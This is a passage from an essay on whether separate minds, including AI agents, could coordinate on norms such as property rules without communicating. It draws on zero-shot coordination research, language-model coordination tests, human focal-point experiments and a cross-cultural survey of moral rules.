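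Hu and colleagues also tried the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own, and give hints to help the team score up to 25 points. In one mismatched pair of self-play agents, one hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second". Other-play discourages such codes because it treats the colours as interchangeable. The table shows average scores.

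| Training | With own training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus practice at judging which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, plus the same practice | 24.06 | 22.07 |

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) identified a gap in the method. Suppose we add an eleventh lever that pays 1.8 half the time and nothing otherwise. Like the lever that always pays 0.9, it is worth 0.9 on average and is the only one of its kind. Other-play rates these two levers equally, so one agent may learn to pull the first and another the second. Treutlein and colleagues proved that the agents will do as well as possible if they all break such ties in the same way, but separate agents were supposed to coordinate without having to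 agree on an arbitrary tie-break.

Some norms stand out from the alternatives, as the odd lever does. If two groups at the spring are alike, swapping them turns a 60–40 split into a 40–60 split but leaves an equal split unchanged. The possession rule doesn't stand out in this way if holders and newcomers have the same stakes. If holders generally have more to lose, the rule works slightly better than its reverse, and agents could find it without any labels.

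But they would have to see the same game. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) studies agents who each observe a possibly mistaken version of the game and know only how such mistakes tend to arise. If two agents each had a one-in-ten chance of misreading which lever gave a reward of 0.9, both would find it only 81 per cent of the time, and their average reward would drop to about 0.73. Minds with different senses might make more mistakes, and neither would have much idea how many the other made.

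### Recent tests with language models

Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can use the meanings of words as well as payoffs, which can make coordination worse. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave them a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess gains the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall blocking Bob's view of the animal. They have not agreed on what the light means, so signalling is worth nothing on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5 points.

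Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, used the light to mean a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean a dog, and each model treated its own reading as the natural one. Programs that the models wrote to play the game often relied on alphabetical order, which puts the cat first in English ("cat", "dog") but the dog first in German (*Hund*, *Katze*).

A game's description and its payoffs can also favor different options. In another game, one lever paid 1.01 and a less valuable one had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid more, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Each choice is sensible if the other player makes it too. When Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the agents consistently removed the wall in the cat and dog game. That is an improvement, but the same instruction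 guided all the agents.

Newer models do much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs for cooperative games and told them the programs would have to work with independently written partners. Each model could test a program only against itself. In one layout of a kitchen game, agents trained by self-play had scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with separately trained ones. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 138 with their own partners and 137 with separately written ones. Programs by models from different companies also worked well together, especially those by the most capable models.

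This is good evidence that capable reasoners can separately arrive at compatible strategies, but weaker evidence about minds of different origins, because the models were trained on much of the same human writing. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchen layouts, so it had probably not memorised solutions to them. But Chirra and colleagues accept that knowledge the models share from their training may have helped, and the models may well have similar ideas about how two cooks divide the work.

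Some of the programs also adjusted to what their partner did. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a similar approach, in which two agents can pick the same card by reading each other's attention. Agents trained by other-play alone have no basis for choosing the same one. The groups at the spring might manage this if each could tell where the other was looking, but civilisations that never meet could not.

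### The better equilibrium or the safer one

Game theorists have proposed general rules for choosing between equilibria. Suppose the two groups must each decide whether to come to the spring armed, with these payoffs:

| | Other comes unarmed | Other comes armed |
|---|---|---|
| **Come unarmed** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Come armed** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching cells are equilibria. The rule of payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone, so both groups should come unarmed. Risk dominance favours the choice that does better when you have no idea what the other will do. If the other is equally likely to come either way, coming unarmed is worth 2 on average and coming armed 2.5, so both should come armed. More generally, if p is the chance that the other comes unarmed, doing so yourself is better when

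4p > 3p + 2(1 − p),

which requires p to be above two-thirds.

Each rule works if both groups use it. If the northerners go by payoff dominance and the southerners by risk dominance, the northerners arrive unarmed, meet an armed group and get nothing. So the groups also have to coordinate on which rule to use. Treutlein and colleagues mention that in 1988 the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten worked out a general theory of equilibrium selection that does not depend on labels. Such a theory could lead two strangers to the same equilibrium only if both had arrived at it.

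Payoff dominance has some appeal as a principle for any rational mind, at least when interests coincide. Goyal and Janssen describe players who reason as members of a team. Each asks which combination of choices would be best for everyone, then does its own part in it. They find this natural when both players want the same thing. But it guarantees a match only when a single combination is best. If nine levers are equally good, the players could follow different plans and fail to match. Each player must also assume that the other reasons as a team member, which is a lot to assume about an armed stranger.

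### Is standing out a reason?

Even if both groups notice the same option, that may not mean they should choose it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1989) argued that being rational does not require us to pick what stands out. Suppose you and I are trying to meet, and the bridge is the most striking place in town. Each of us has a reason to go there only if we expect the other to go. If I try to work out what you expect, I have to consider what you think I will do, so neither of us finds an independent reason to go. Gilbert suggested that in such cases "we do not reason. We act blindly," though she was glad that people are guided by what stands out.

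Goyal and Janssen report that she made the same point about precedent. Meeting you at the bridge yesterday gives me no reason to go back unless I expect you to go back too.

If Gilbert is right, focal points depend on a disposition that humans happen to share, and a mind without it would not be making a mistake. One reply is that the disposition can be very weak and still be enough. In the lever game, suppose the other player pulls the odd lever with probability q and otherwise pulls one of the nine at random. Pulling the odd lever yourself is then better when

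0.9q > (1 − q)/9,

which comes to q > 0.11. If you had no idea which of the ten levers the other would pull, you would put q at 0.10. So even a slight suspicion that the odd lever is special to the other player gives you a reason to choose it, and if the other player can work this out, you have a reason to raise your estimate.

This seems a fair answer where a mismatch does little harm, but it does not work in the armed meeting. There, a group should come unarmed only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too, and a slight suspicion is not enough. Gilbert's objection is therefore most serious for norms that leave an agent exposed if it follows them alone.

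### Dividing one unit of water

The groups in the lever game want the same thing, but the groups at the spring each want more of the water. They may therefore disagree about which rule is fair even if both want a deal.

Suppose they have one unit of water to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. The northern group values every drop equally, so a share of x is worth x to it. For the southern group the first drops matter most, and its share of 1 − x is worth √(1 − x). The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

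x√(1 − x).

This is largest when x = 2/3, so the northerners get 0.667 and the southerners 0.333. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed instead that each side should get the same fraction of the best result it could possibly have. Here the best result for each side is worth 1, so the rule requires

x = √(1 − x),

which gives the northerners 0.618 and the southerners 0.382.

Each group might sincerely believe in the rule that favours it. The northerners would then claim 0.667 of the water and the southerners 0.382, a total of 1.049. The deal would fail because the claims exceed the water available, although either division would have been much better for both groups than nothing. If each group believed in the rule that favoured the other, the claims would total 0.951, and the deal would succeed with a little water left over.

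Further reasoning may not settle the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, because both rest on respectable principles. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares several such rules. These two are both impartial, waste nothing and give the same answer whatever units each side measures its utility in. Under the Nash rule, removing an option that nobody would have chosen never changes the outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lacks that property, but it guarantees that neither side loses when there is more to share, which the Nash rule does not.

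A utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of the two utilities, would give the northerners 0.75. But the result depends on the scale of each side's utility, as in the earlier case of merging utility functions, and two minds with different origins would have no obvious way to agree on a scale.

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when learning agents disagree in this way. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In games with several ways to cooperate, they did slightly worse when they had learned the same idea of fairness and much worse when they had learned different ones.

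In one of these games, two players move around a grid to collect coins. They gain the most in total by always taking certain coins together, but one of them then gains more than the other. Utilitarian agents accept this, while agents that dislike inequality want the less fortunate player to take some coins alone from time to time. Stastny and colleagues scored each pair so that 1 meant doing as well as possible by one of the two standards. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents 0.95. A mixed pair scored either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player held which view. As with the water, this is probably because each player holds the view that favours itself in one arrangement and the view that favours its partner in the other. The agents also sometimes mistook each other's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

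When one agent could switch standards after noticing a disagreement, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent could switch. But a flexible agent ends up following the standard of a stubborn one, so each agent has some reason to be stubborn. Agents that never meet also can't switch in this way, because they can't notice that they disagree.

### Rival rules of property

The same difficulty affects ownership. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* gives the example of two cars approaching a crossroads. One rule is that the driver who will get there first keeps going, and another is that the driver on the more important road does. Either rule prevents collisions if everyone follows it, but drivers who follow different rules may well crash into each other.

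The two groups at the spring have at least five rules to choose from. Suppose the northern group arrived at dawn and lives closer. The southern group arrived at noon, but it lined the basin with stones last year and is now thirstier.

| Rule | Who gets the water |
|---|---|
| First possession | North |
| Nearness | North |
| Labour | South |
| Need | South |
| Equal shares | Half each |

If each group picked one of these rules at random, their claims would fit together 36 per cent of the time. They would claim too much 32 per cent of the time and too little 32 per cent of the time. But a group may well prefer a rule that favours it, and if they all chose that way, each would claim the whole spring.

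The rules differ in how much the groups must know about each other. To apply the rule of need, the northerners would have to know how much water a southerner's body needs, which could be hard to judge if the southerners were a different species. Labour leaves traces, but a stranger might take the stones for a natural formation. Nearness depends on where people live and perhaps on how they travel. Both groups can usually see who is at the spring now, and both can see how to halve a pool. This gives first possession and equal shares an advantage among agents that cannot talk, whether or not those rules are fairer.

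Even these two norms can be interpreted in more than one way. The northerners might count as first because they drank from the spring first, while the southerners think the group that saw it first should count. If there are 10 northerners and 30 southerners, equal shares could mean half the water for each group, or equal amounts per person, which would give the southerners three-quarters. Dividing the water per person would be even harder if one of the beings could copy itself.

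The groups must also agree on what can be owned and who can own it. One group might think a spring can be owned, while the other thinks only the water already in someone's jars can be. A third view is that a group can own only the right to drink at dawn. As for owners, the northerners might recognise only individuals and the southerners only families, or one group might not recognise the other as an owner at all.

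### Do boundaries stand out to every mind?

Critch tries to avoid this sort of arbitrariness by appealing to boundaries. A skin or a fence is there no matter who looks at it, so someone who reflects on a norm about it can easily imagine many others reflecting on the same norm. Critch thinks this makes such norms good focal points. The argument has some force, because what happens inside an animal depends mostly on what is already inside it, and a mind that ignored this would predict animals badly.

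*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* explains how Critch makes the idea more exact. An agent has an interior, and a boundary through which it senses and acts on its environment. The boundary is intact over a period if little information gets in or out by any other route. This makes boundaries a matter of fact, but also of degree, and the definition doesn't specify how much leakage to allow. Suppose outside causes account for 2 per cent of what happens in a southerner's body, 10 per cent in the southern camp and 15 per cent in the southern valley. A mind that ignored leaks below 5 per cent would see a boundary only at the skin. With a limit of 12 per cent it would also see one around the camp, and with a limit of 20 per cent it would see one around the whole valley too.

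The post concedes that the definition does not fix how boundaries should appear, so it is unclear how to apply them in the real world. It also suggests that an agent's interior can expand to include whatever the agent can reliably predict, including how trusted companions will behave. This creates a problem at the spring, because if each group has found the water free every morning for years, each may reasonably regard the water as part of its interior and see the other's arrival as an intrusion.

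Minds with different bodies or lifespans might also divide up the world differently. The post borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a used computer would normally sell for about $550, but a buyer who can read the seller's pleasure at the offer can push the price lower. The post treats the seller's thoughts as something a boundary ought to protect. But in a species whose skin changed colour with its mood, everyone would know how everyone else felt about a price, and perhaps nobody would consider it an intrusion to read a face. A being that lived for a million years might see a fence as something that lasts only a moment, like a ripple.

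These replies are weaker when applied to bodies. Killing someone destroys the boundary under almost any way of drawing it, provided the killer can recognise the victim as an agent. Non-aggression also has no equally good alternative, whereas driving on the left works as well as driving on the right. Constant raiding can be stable, but it leaves both sides worse off. The argument from boundaries therefore supports a rule against attacking bodies much better than it supports any particular rule about things.

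However, agents that notice the same boundary could still adopt different norms about it. The same wall is compatible with a norm that visitors must wait for permission and a norm that hosts give way to visitors. Critch favours permission, but two groups without a common language cannot ask for it or grant it. They could stay out by default, which requires no messages and would protect people and tents. This works less well for something that both need to use. Hayler and colleagues describe two self-driving cars that met at a narrow passage and hesitated, each trying to let the other go first. Similarly, if each group thought the spring lay inside the other's boundary, neither would use it because both would be waiting for an invitation.

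## What people do when they must coordinate without talking

People who have to match a stranger's choice without talking usually do better than chance, at least when both want the same thing. Thomas Schelling described some of the first trials in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one, people named heads or tails and succeeded if a partner named the same side. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36 of the 42 participants chose heads. People normally say "heads or tails" in that order, which makes heads the likelier guess, even though tails would have worked just as well.

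Researchers measure such results with a coordination index, the chance that two players drawn at random from the group made the same choice. If n people took part and m of them chose a given option, that option adds

m(m − 1) / n(n − 1)

to the index. For Schelling's trial the total is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5)/(42 × 41), or 0.75. People tossing coins would have scored about 0.5.

Schelling thought that a clue like this should still work when the prizes are unequal. Suppose you get $3 and I get $2 if we both say heads, and the reverse if we both say tails. If we each go for the larger prize, you say heads, I say tails and neither of us gets anything. In a passage that Isoni and colleagues quote, Schelling argued that rational players would have the discipline to take the smaller prize when the clue favoured the other player.

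Schelling called his own experiments unscientific. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) reported controlled ones, and later researchers borrowed its method of asking people to pick an option and then guess what somebody else had picked. In another task, players saw circles and squares on a grid and tried to assign each circle to the same square as their partner did. They could give each circle to the nearest square, keep a cluster of circles together, or give each square the same number of circles. Researchers call the cluster rule "accession", which is also Hume's name for the rule that you own whatever is closely attached to what you already own. Rules like those of property helped players agree on where the circles should go, even though nobody owned them.

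### Guessing at others or reasoning as a team

There are two theories of how people coordinate without talking. In one, players reason at different levels. A level-0 player picks whatever appeals to them. A level-1 player expects others to do that, and picks the option most of them seem likely to choose. A level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. In the other theory, players use the team reasoning that Goyal and Janssen describe to choose a rule for matching.

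Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested both theories in Amsterdam and Nottingham in 2010. They told some players to pick an item from a list, others to guess what someone had picked, and others to coordinate. One Dutch list was Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Few people would pick Mannheim for its own sake, but it is the only one that is not a capital, so a team could settle on it. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (2024), by Gneezy and Rottenstreich, reports that 17 per cent of the Dutch players chose Mannheim when guessing and 44 per cent when coordinating. That favours team reasoning, because players who relied on what others would pick should have chosen it about equally often in both tasks.

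The English players behaved more as the theory of levels predicts. From a list of Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, 51 per cent chose Paris when guessing and 61 per cent when coordinating. Two of these players would match at least 41 per cent of the time, and two of the Dutch players at least 27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if they had chosen at random. Bardsley and colleagues took this as a sign of skill, since most players in each place had found the method the others there were using. But someone from Amsterdam who looked for the odd town would fail to match someone from Nottingham who looked for the famous one. The players in the two countries saw different lists, though, so where they lived may not explain all of the difference.

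Gneezy and Rottenstreich were more skeptical of how well people coordinate without talking. They gave students in San Diego three cards, two naming American presidents and one naming a Chinese city, and paid $5 to those who chose the same card as their partner. The students shuffled the cards first so that nobody could use the cards' order to coordinate. Other students got $5 if they and a partner both picked the card that an earlier participant had judged the odd one out.

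| Cards | Chose the city to coordinate | Chose the city as the different one | Chance of a match when coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 87% | 47% |
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Shanghai | 74% | 94% | 58% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 92% | 33% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 80% | 34% |

Most students coordinated by choosing the city when the presidents were obscure. When the presidents were famous, the students matched no more often than chance, even though they would all have won if they had all chosen the city. Other students easily saw that the city was different.

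This is a problem for arguments that a norm will spread because it stands out to every mind. People may notice an option but not choose it if something else also attracts their attention.

### When the players want different things

In these games, it made no difference to the players which option they matched on. Gneezy and Rottenstreich had already studied games where it did matter, in a 2008 paper with Vincent Crawford, *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. Two players chose between options called X and Y. In one version, they both got $5 for any match. In the others, one player got a little more if they matched on X, and the other got a little more if they matched on Y. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng summarise the results in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (2020).

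| Payoffs for a match | Chose X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to make players match less often than if they had tossed coins. Players tended to choose the option that favoured their partner, so greed does not explain the failure. If 30 per cent of one side and 74 per cent of the other choose X, about half of all players choose X, but only 40 per cent of pairs match. When the differences were larger, most players on both sides chose the option with their own larger prize, which also led to mismatches. Other researchers later tripled the payoffs, but players were no more likely to use the label when their interests conflicted.

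The result also bears on the odd lever in Hu and colleagues' game, which AI agents could find because no other lever had the same payoff. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) that gave people a similar choice. Two players earned 10 and 9 if both chose the first option, 9 and 10 if both chose the second, 9 and 8 if both chose the third, and nothing if their choices differed. Players who chose at random between the first two would match half the time and average 4.75, so each would do better if both chose the third. Only 5.6 per cent of players chose it. When the third option paid 9 to each player, 69 per cent did.

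So people did not favor an option just because it was the only one of its kind, but they apparently did when it was also an equal split. Equal splits are common in many kinds of bargaining experiments. Isoni and colleagues warn in their review that this may be because people like equality or feel guilty about taking more, rather than because equal splits stand out. An agent without those feelings might recognize an equal split but have no particular reason to choose it.

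Clues about the players seem to work better. In a 1993 experiment by Cooper and others, matching on one option gave the row player 600 points and the column player 200, and matching on the other reversed this. With no clue, the players reached the outcome that favoured the row player about 19 per cent of the time. When the row player chose first, they reached it about 62 per cent of the time, even though the column player could not see the choice. A message from the row player raised this to 96 per cent.

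The column player had learned only who went first, and often gave way to that player. This gives some support to rules that favour whoever reaches a spring first, but people are used to queueing and may find such rules more natural than other minds would.

People can also coordinate using less appealing clues about each other, such as gender. Holm reported in 2000 that Swedish students of both sexes were more likely to go for the larger prize if they knew the other player was a woman. This helped men and women coordinate with each other, but two women tended to clash. In an American sample, Holm found the effect only among women. A visible difference between two groups might settle who gives way at the spring, but only if both groups interpret it the same way.

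A stronger clue can partly overcome a conflict of interest. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) showed 210 people pies with one red slice and the rest white, and paid those who chose the same slice as their partner. The pies had between two and eleven slices, and the red slice stood out more when there were more white ones. People chose it about 20 per cent more often with eleven slices than with two, whether or not their interests conflicted. But in most of the games where one slice offered a more equal division than another, the number of slices made no difference.

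In a second experiment, 98 people saw pies of every size, and in almost every game they chose red more often than people who had seen only one size. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think these participants learned to use the red slice where it was obvious, then did the same with smaller pies. Groups might similarly extend a property rule from clear cases to doubtful ones, but this would not help two groups that started from different clear cases.

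### Claiming what is nearest

*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) introduced the bargaining table, the closest thing in the laboratory to a tacit rule of property. Two players see a grid of 81 squares. Each has a base on one side, and discs worth money lie between the bases. Without talking, each player claims as many discs as he or she likes. If both claim any of the same discs, neither gets anything. Otherwise, each keeps what he or she claimed. A disc's distance from either base does not affect its value.

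The table shows how much of the available money players could expect to win, depending on whether each had a disc nearby.

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | Both discs equally far from both players |
|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 84% | 47% |
| £6 and £5 | 65% | 49% |
| £8 and £3 | 51% | 46% |
| £10 and £1 | 37% | 35% |

Nearness helped players coordinate a great deal when the discs were equally valuable, but hardly at all when one was worth ten times as much as the other. With discs worth £6 and £5, 76 per cent of the players on one side and 78 per cent on the other claimed the nearer disc. Two such players would therefore follow the same rule about 65 per cent of the time. In the earlier contest over a prize of 4, a rule was worth having only if groups had at least a 68 per cent chance of sharing it. Nearness would fall just short of that, even among people who shared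 a culture and could see the same table.

When the discs are unequal, the players want different outcomes, and one of them also ends up with more. In *The Pizza Night Game*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) separated these two effects in an experiment with 200 students. In their game, each disc might be worth £13 to one player and £8 to the other. One player does better than the other whichever discs they take, but neither has a reason to prefer a particular disc. Of those who claimed a single disc, between 87 and 96 per cent claimed the nearer one. This held even when each disc was worth £17 to one player and £4 to the other. The conflict over who got which disc was therefore a greater obstacle to coordination than the inequality.

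The same students also played games in which the discs were worth different amounts and neither was nearer. Two players succeeded only if they claimed different discs. When the discs were worth £11 and £10, only 21 per cent of those who claimed one disc took the better one, so in most pairs both players would have claimed the £10 disc out of politeness. When the discs were worth £17 and £4, 73 per cent took the better one. Pairs would have succeeded about 33 per cent of the time in the first game and 39 per cent in the second, compared with 50 per cent if each player had tossed a coin.

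Isoni and colleagues found that players who knew only what the discs were worth to themselves were less likely to follow the clue and claim the nearer disc than players who could see that their interests conflicted. The researchers had expected the opposite. Strangers at a spring are probably in the same position as the first group of players, since each side knows how thirsty it is but not how thirsty the other is. But Sitzia and Zheng found in 2019 that two people deciding together used such clues more often than people deciding alone, especially when the larger prize was only slightly better than the smaller one. This may matter at the spring, where the parties are groups.

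The 2025 experiment by Isoni and colleagues changed the rules so that a player lost only the discs that both players had claimed. Under this rule, no player can earn less by claiming every disc. Suppose there are two discs, one near each of us. If you claim the one near you and I claim both, I get the one near me and you get nothing. If we both claim both, neither of us gets anything. Across 24 games with 100 participants, the proportion who claimed everything ranged from 35 to 63 per cent, and exceeded half in only four games. Most of the others claimed a share that would have divided all the discs as equally as possible, and they preferred discs near their own base. Many people therefore left the discs near a stranger unclaimed, even though they had nothing to lose by claiming them. Some also declined an advantage that the position of the discs gave them.

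Besides nearness, people can base a claim on what they contribute. In 1992, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden dealt two players four cards each and paid £10 for the four aces together. The players had to pool their aces and then demand shares of the money without talking. If their demands came to more than £10, they got nothing. When each held two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5. When one held one ace and the other three, they could split the money equally or in proportion to their aces. Of the players with one ace, 48 per cent demanded £5 and 33 per cent £2.50. Of those with three, 52 per cent demanded £5, 24 per cent £6 and only 12 per cent £7.50. At least 17 per cent of such pairs would have failed because one asked for half and the other for £6 or £7.50, even though the players belonged to the same society and had only two obvious rules to choose from.

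Players at the bargaining table claimed the nearer disc though nobody had told them it was theirs, which is fairly good evidence that people can settle on a rule like property without talking. It doesn't show that people who had never known property would invent it. Isoni and colleagues suggest that a disc's closeness to a player may bring ownership to mind. Their 2020 review leaves open whether conventions come from focal points or focal points from conventions. If focal points come from conventions, players claim the nearer disc because they already live with property, and a mind unfamiliar with property might ignore the distance.

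### When one outcome is better for both

Players can coordinate without labels if they can see that one outcome is better for both. In the Pizza Night experiment, some games offered one division that was better for at least one player and worse for neither. Between 80 and 91 per cent of the students who claimed a single disc made the claim that fitted that division, even when it was unequal or the position of the discs suggested a different one. Such an outcome seems a more promising basis for agreement between unlike minds than any label, because they would need to understand only the payoffs.

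However, a mismatch in those games left both players with nothing, so neither option was safer. Isoni and colleagues mention a game by López-Pérez and others (2015) that was more like the meeting at which each group had to decide whether to bring weapons. Each player could take a certain 90 points or try for 110, which they got only if the other player tried for it too. Otherwise they got nothing. Trying for 110 therefore gives a higher score on average only if the chance that the other player does the same is above 90/110, or about 82 per cent. Only 16 per cent of games ended with both players on 110, and 35 per cent ended with both on 90. In the rest, one player trusted the other and got nothing. The players had a common background and were playing for modest sums, so it would be optimistic to expect more trust between armed strangers.

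### Players from different cultures

Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, ran an online experiment with more than 1,000 people, most of them in India or the United States. Players earned money by choosing the same colour as their partner. Purple paid one player more, orange paid the other more, and green paid both the same but slightly less in total. Players in India chose purple or orange more often than players in the United States did.

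According to the 2020 review by Isoni and colleagues, green was the most common choice when no colour stood out. When Jackson and Xing made one of the unequal colours stand out, Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow the prompt. Americans responded more strongly when green stood out. So the effect of the same prompt depended on what people already expected.

The Santa Fe Institute, where Jackson is an external professor, reports that players planned better with partners from their own culture and were poor at predicting what partners from the other culture would do. Jackson suggested in *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014) that one culture can settle into obeying the law and another into breaking it, and that both patterns can last.

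*Collectivism-individualism* finds that Chinese players coordinated better with one another than Israeli players did. Most Chinese players relied on closeness or accession, while the Israelis were split among four strategies. The study links this to China's more collectivist culture. It also gives the simpler explanation that people match more easily when they choose from fewer rules. The Chinese players' advantage might not carry over to games with Israeli partners, because a group can agree on a rule that outsiders do not use.

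### Agents with no shared culture or senses

Strong agreement within each of two groups can make agreement between them less likely. Suppose 80 per cent of northerners would give the spring to whoever arrived first, 10 per cent to whoever had worked on it and 10 per cent to both groups equally. Among southerners, 80 per cent favour work, 10 per cent first arrival and 10 per cent equal shares. Two northerners then have the same rule 66 per cent of the time, and so do two southerners. A northerner and a southerner have the same rule only 17 per cent of the time, about half as often as if each had picked one of the three rules at random. We therefore cannot infer from high scores among people from one country how well they would coordinate with people from elsewhere.

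Agents that shared no senses would lose some clues. According to research that Rojo Arjona and colleagues cite, red attracts human attention more than other colours do, but all eleven slices would look the same to an agent that could not tell red from white. An agent that could detect any difference between the slices could still pick out the one unlike the other ten, so being the odd one out depends less on human eyes than being red does. The conditions of the bargaining experiment are harder to reproduce, because the experimenters showed both players the same grid and told each what the other could see. Strangers with different senses would have to work out whether the other party had noticed that one pool was nearer, and whether it knew that they had noticed too.

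Having little in common might occasionally help agents coordinate. The students in San Diego failed to use the odd card when the other two were famous, and did better when nothing on the cards was famous. Minds from different worlds would share no celebrities to distract them. But to agree on the odd one out, they would have to sort things the same way. Tianjin is the odd card for anyone who knows about presidents and cities. A reader who knew only the alphabet might also choose Tianjin, because it is the shortest name, but might equally choose James Buchanan, the only name without an "i".

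## How far human societies agree on moral rules

The coordination experiments compared people from a few countries, nearly all of whom had grown up with money and shops. Anthropologists have described hundreds of other societies, some of which had little contact with the rest of the world until recently. If a rule such as respect for possession appears in all of them, people may have arrived at it independently many times.

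Philosophers disagreed about how far societies share moral rules long before anyone could check. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle was disregarded or condemned by some whole society. Hume thought that people of every nation and age had admired justice, courage and fidelity. In 2007 Jesse Prinz sided with Locke, writing that "Moral rules show amazing variation across cultures". Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon complained in 2010 that nobody had done the research needed to tell whether every culture even had moral norms.

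### Seven behaviours in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) quote all these writers and try to settle the matter from ethnographic records. In their theory, morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Game theory distinguishes several such problems, including the contests over possession and the repeated dilemmas described earlier. From these problems they derived seven kinds of behaviour and predicted that people everywhere would regard them as good. They expected people to condemn one of the seven only where it hindered some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other to rob a bank.

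Curry and colleagues used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, to study 60 societies chosen at random from within six regions of the world. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each of these societies, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year. They collected the paragraphs that the archive's indexers had filed under ethics or norms, and searched the rest by subject and keyword. This gave them 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704.

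Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed. They found 962 moral judgements, and 961 of them presented the behaviour as good.

| Behaviour | Favourable paragraphs | Societies | Share of the 60 |
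|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 | 90% |
| Helping family | 214 | 47 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 | 73% |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 | 58% |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 | 53% |
| Dividing a disputed resource | 17 | 9 | 15% |

The six regions did not differ significantly in how often each behaviour appeared. Where a society is missing from a row, the coders found no evidence that it judged the behaviour either good or bad. The average society had evidence for 4.4 of the seven behaviours, and societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to have evidence for more (a correlation of 0.43). Curry and colleagues infer that fuller records would fill many of the gaps. This is probably partly right, but the number of paragraphs accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation between societies.

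Some societies may seem to lack a moral rule only because nobody stated it. One earlier survey, which Curry and colleagues list in a supplement, found an explicit ban on incest in only 33 of 129 societies, but I doubt that the other 96 approved of it.

The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. Suppose that one society in five rejected the idea of dividing a disputed resource, and that ethnographers recorded rejection as readily as approval. There would still be about a 13 per cent chance that nine societies chosen at random all approved of it. On the same assumptions, the chance for property, with 54 societies, is less than one in 100,000.

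### Open theft on Chuuk

The one unfavourable judgement concerns property. An ethnographer of Chuuk, in Micronesia, wrote in 1977 that people there admired open theft because it showed that the thief was dominant and unafraid. Curry and colleagues did not count the society as an exception, because seven other paragraphs describe its people approving of respect for property. They suggest that, in this case, people valued the display of toughness more than respect for property.

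It is plausible that a society can respect property and still admire theft as a show of toughness, since stealing would take no courage if owners didn't mind. But this explanation also makes the theory hard to refute. If any of the seven values can outrank another, then even a society that admired theft much more often might count as one that respects property but ranks toughness above it. A stranger who leaves jars of water by the spring needs to know which value usually takes priority to predict whether they will be stolen.

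Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies rank the seven values. They came across 18 other conflicts between the values, nine of them between family and group, but the sources did not present one side as good and the other as bad. They had the impression that societies ranked the values differently, with some putting family ahead of group and others doing the reverse.

### What counted as agreement

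The coders followed loose instructions on property. Any mention of "property rights" counted as approval, even though an ethnographer might use that phrase for a practice that local people would describe differently. A ban on theft also counted if it covered only theft from one's own group, so the 54 societies could include some that allowed their members to rob outsiders.

The societies also varied considerably in who could own what. Men, women, children or chiefs might own land, movable goods or other people. Curry and colleagues accept that each of these narrower rules would have been less common than a general rule of respecting property. Two groups that both punished the theft of tools would count as respecting property even if they disagreed about who could own a spring.

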